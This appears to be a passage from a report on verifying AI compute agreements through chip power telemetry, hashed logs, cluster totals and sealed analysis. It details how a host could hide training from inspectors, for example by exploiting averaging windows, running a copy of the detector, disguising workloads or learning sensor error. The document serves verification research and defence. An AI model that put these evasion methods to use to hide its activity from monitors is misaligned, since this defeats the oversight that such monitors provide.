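With one-minute averages, the host can hide short bursts of training. If it trains for ten seconds in every minute, the chip does four hours of training a day, but the average rises only from 400 to 440 watts, which could pass for heavier use. With a daily total, the host can hide the two-hour run completely by letting the chip idle at 80 watts for 89 minutes.

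The host doesn't even need to leave the chip idle, because the energy cost of an operation varies. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy than multiplying other numbers. A host can declare a job, run it on numbers that need little energy, and spend the saving on hidden work. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job uses. Each declared operation costs between r<sub>low</sub> and r<sub>high</sub>, each hidden one costs r<sub>hidden</sub>, and b allows for uncertainty about idle power and cooling. As a share of capacity, the hidden work can then be at most:

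h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) / r<sub>hidden</sub> + b

With energies in trillionths of a joule, the A100 measurements give 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16. h is the worst case for the inspector, since a busier chip has less time for hidden work and a less busy one can conceal less of it. The result can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast.

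This upper limit is too pessimistic because it assumes that the hidden work consists of multiplying zeros. Operations in a real language model use about five times as much energy, and with that value the formula still gives about 0.40 at the worst value of h. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the figure to 0.059, but only if the inspector can also re-run the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and can rule out some kinds of hidden work. No deployable method yet gives the inspector the clock speed.

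### Totals, hashed logs and sealed analysis

The host can also combine readings from many chips, withhold the details until the inspector asks for a sample, or release only the result of an analysis.

| Method | What the host can read | What the inspector can verify | What becomes easier to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer averages | Everything it sends | When the chips were busy, or roughly how much energy they used | Short bursts of training |
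| Cluster totals | Everything it sends, and each chip's own readings | Whether a large training run is under way | Small jobs, or the removal of a few chips |
| Hashed logs, opened for sampled periods | The full log | Full detail for the sampled periods, and that nobody later changes the rest | A short violation that the sample misses |
| Sealed analysis or a proof | Its own data, the agreed program and the result | The answer to one agreed question | Anything the program doesn't recognise |

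Cluster totals suit an agreement that restricts only large training runs. In the invented trace, each chip's power swings by 210 watts in every step. The swings of 1,000 chips add up to 210 kilowatts if the chips train together, but mostly cancel out, leaving about 7 kilowatts, if they work independently. The total therefore hides individual jobs but shows the rhythm of a large run. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the software still found every run when the main training job's share of the AI load fell to 20 per cent.

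Fast readings for the cluster and slow ones for each chip would therefore be a better compromise than one reading per chip per second. The host could also insist that the meter filter out rapid changes before anything records them. With a sharp filter, the meter would need to take about 3.4 readings a second to preserve the training rhythm. The filter would remove the high-frequency detail that Gargiulo and Kulp's probe captured, but not all the slow patterns that Chaudhuri and colleagues used, so the host would still want a total rather than a meter on every chip.

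A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm that training produces in the power draw. Inspectors would then need a second meter, either between the chips and the battery or on the battery, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

Companies that contribute to one total may not want to show their readings to one another or to their government. In *Penrose*, Davies (2025) proposes a system that adds up encrypted performance data from many users' chips, so that the chip's designer learns the combined result but not each user's data. A treaty could use similar cryptography, but each company would still have to prove that it had entered its signed readings rather than invented ones.

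Hashed logs keep the detail without disclosing most of it:

1. Every hour, the signing device hashes the detailed readings together with a random number. It signs the hash and sends it to the inspector.
2. The host keeps the readings.
3. At the end of the month, the two sides jointly draw some hours at random.
4. The host hands over the readings and random numbers for those hours, and the inspector checks them against the hashes.

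As with redacted records, the random numbers prevent guessing, and the host can supply their seed. A host that can't produce the data for a selected hour fails the inspection.

The sample can be small if the violation is long. A training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in the draft agreement, would take 10,000 H100s about 69 hours. If the inspector opens 29 of the month's 720 hours, it has a 95 per cent chance of seeing part of that run, and the host keeps 96 per cent of its log private. But in one hour the same chips could do 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which is above the level at which the agreement requires monitoring. The sample would have a 96 per cent chance of missing that run. Even when the sample includes part of a violation, the inspector may learn of it weeks later.

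*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies this idea to all the data that enter and leave a data centre. The host would send the selected parts for analysis to a sealed facility much like the trusted clusters proposed for network taps. A later check of the hashed data can't catch messages hidden in the timing of the data or in packet headers, so a gateway device would remove them.

Sealed analysis discloses least, but its results are hard to check. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a program that might run in such a facility. The program learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of hidden training. On one H200 running a small language model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

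The same program can fail without visible signs. It sets its alarm threshold from a recording of declared work, and the host controls the chip while the inspector makes that recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 pieces of declared work in the recording, the program missed the best-disguised training completely. It still flagged ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. Behind an information barrier, the inspector could not tell whether a "nothing undeclared" result came from a working program or a compromised one. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and later test the program with well-disguised training.

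The sealed computer could also leak what it analyses. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) warns that a language model reads memory in a predictable order, which another user of the machine might observe even when the chip protects the memory's contents. A facility with no other users avoids that risk.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a declared job ran without revealing the model or the data. They can't show that the host's other chips did no undeclared work, so the inspector would still need power readings or a count of chips to look for it. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass some proofs of inference with little computation.

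### Shaping the work to look compliant

A host that reads every record knows what the inspector will see, so it could adjust a hidden training run until the telemetry looked unsuspicious.

The host can learn most of what the telemetry reveals anyway, because it chose the jobs and can put its own meter next to the inspector's. Encrypting the inspector's power readings would therefore barely slow it down. Knowing the inspector's test would help a cheating host far more than those readings would. When Rahman and Tajdari gave evaders access to their detection software, one tactic was to run a copy of it and train only while the copy estimated the probability of training at below 30 per cent. Such tactics escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After the software was trained on some of these tactics, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the work disguised by tactics it had not seen.

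Disguise also slows training. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The most effective mixed small updates to the model into ordinary inference. Their software at first detected this method only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

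Kimpson and colleagues assumed the host knew the software and its alarm threshold. Of eight ways to disguise training, only large variations in the amount of work per step hid much of it. The best version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute periods without slowing the chips. But in a small real training experiment, a model trained this way needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same quality. Over a simulated day, the inspector still caught 87 per cent of such runs.

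That slowdown might not stop a determined state, because it would only stretch the 69-hour run to about 134 hours, less than six days. The longer run gives the inspector more chances to detect it, but in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence didn't build up over time, so this test would never have caught them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying a state's work from power readings would be difficult. The newer results are more encouraging, but they come from simulations or small experiments, and the researchers invented the disguises themselves.

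### What the host doesn't already know

The host learns nothing new from data on the power, utilisation and traffic of its own jobs, but it can learn something new from several other kinds of data.

Telemetry can reveal the error in the inspector's sensors. If they all read 2 per cent low, a host can discover this by comparing the readings with its own meters, much as a fuel plant could with the inspector's scale. It could then draw extra power, enough for about 200 chips in a facility of 10,000, without the readings exceeding its declared total. The remedy, as with the scale, is for the inspector to withhold exact readings until the next recalibration.

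Random checks also lose their value if the host learns too soon which chips are being checked. Suppose a network tap records traffic from a different group of chips each hour. A host that can see which group is being recorded can train on the others. The tap should therefore store its sample and reveal which group it recorded only after the hour is over.

The same applies to tests that give the chip a task. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores ways to estimate how busy a chip is by timing small computations on it, even if neither the chip nor the computer around it can be trusted. A host that knew when the task was coming could pause its hidden work beforehand. The inspector can safely let the host read the task and the answer after the test.

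The inspector should keep the scores from its analysis secret for longer. A host that sees its score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 learns that its latest disguise is working, whereas it can learn little from a single monthly result. An honest host would still need to see the evidence behind an accusation, so the agreement could require the inspector to release the relevant scores once an investigation begins.

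Finally, a cloud company may not know what its customers run on its chips, and its government may know even less. If government officials carry out the release check, readable telemetry could show them which models a foreign customer uses, or when a domestic company is preparing a new one. The data centre's operator could check the detailed records instead and pass on only signed cluster totals and hashes. This would keep the details from the government, but the operator would still see them, so customers would need a say in which measurements the sensors take.
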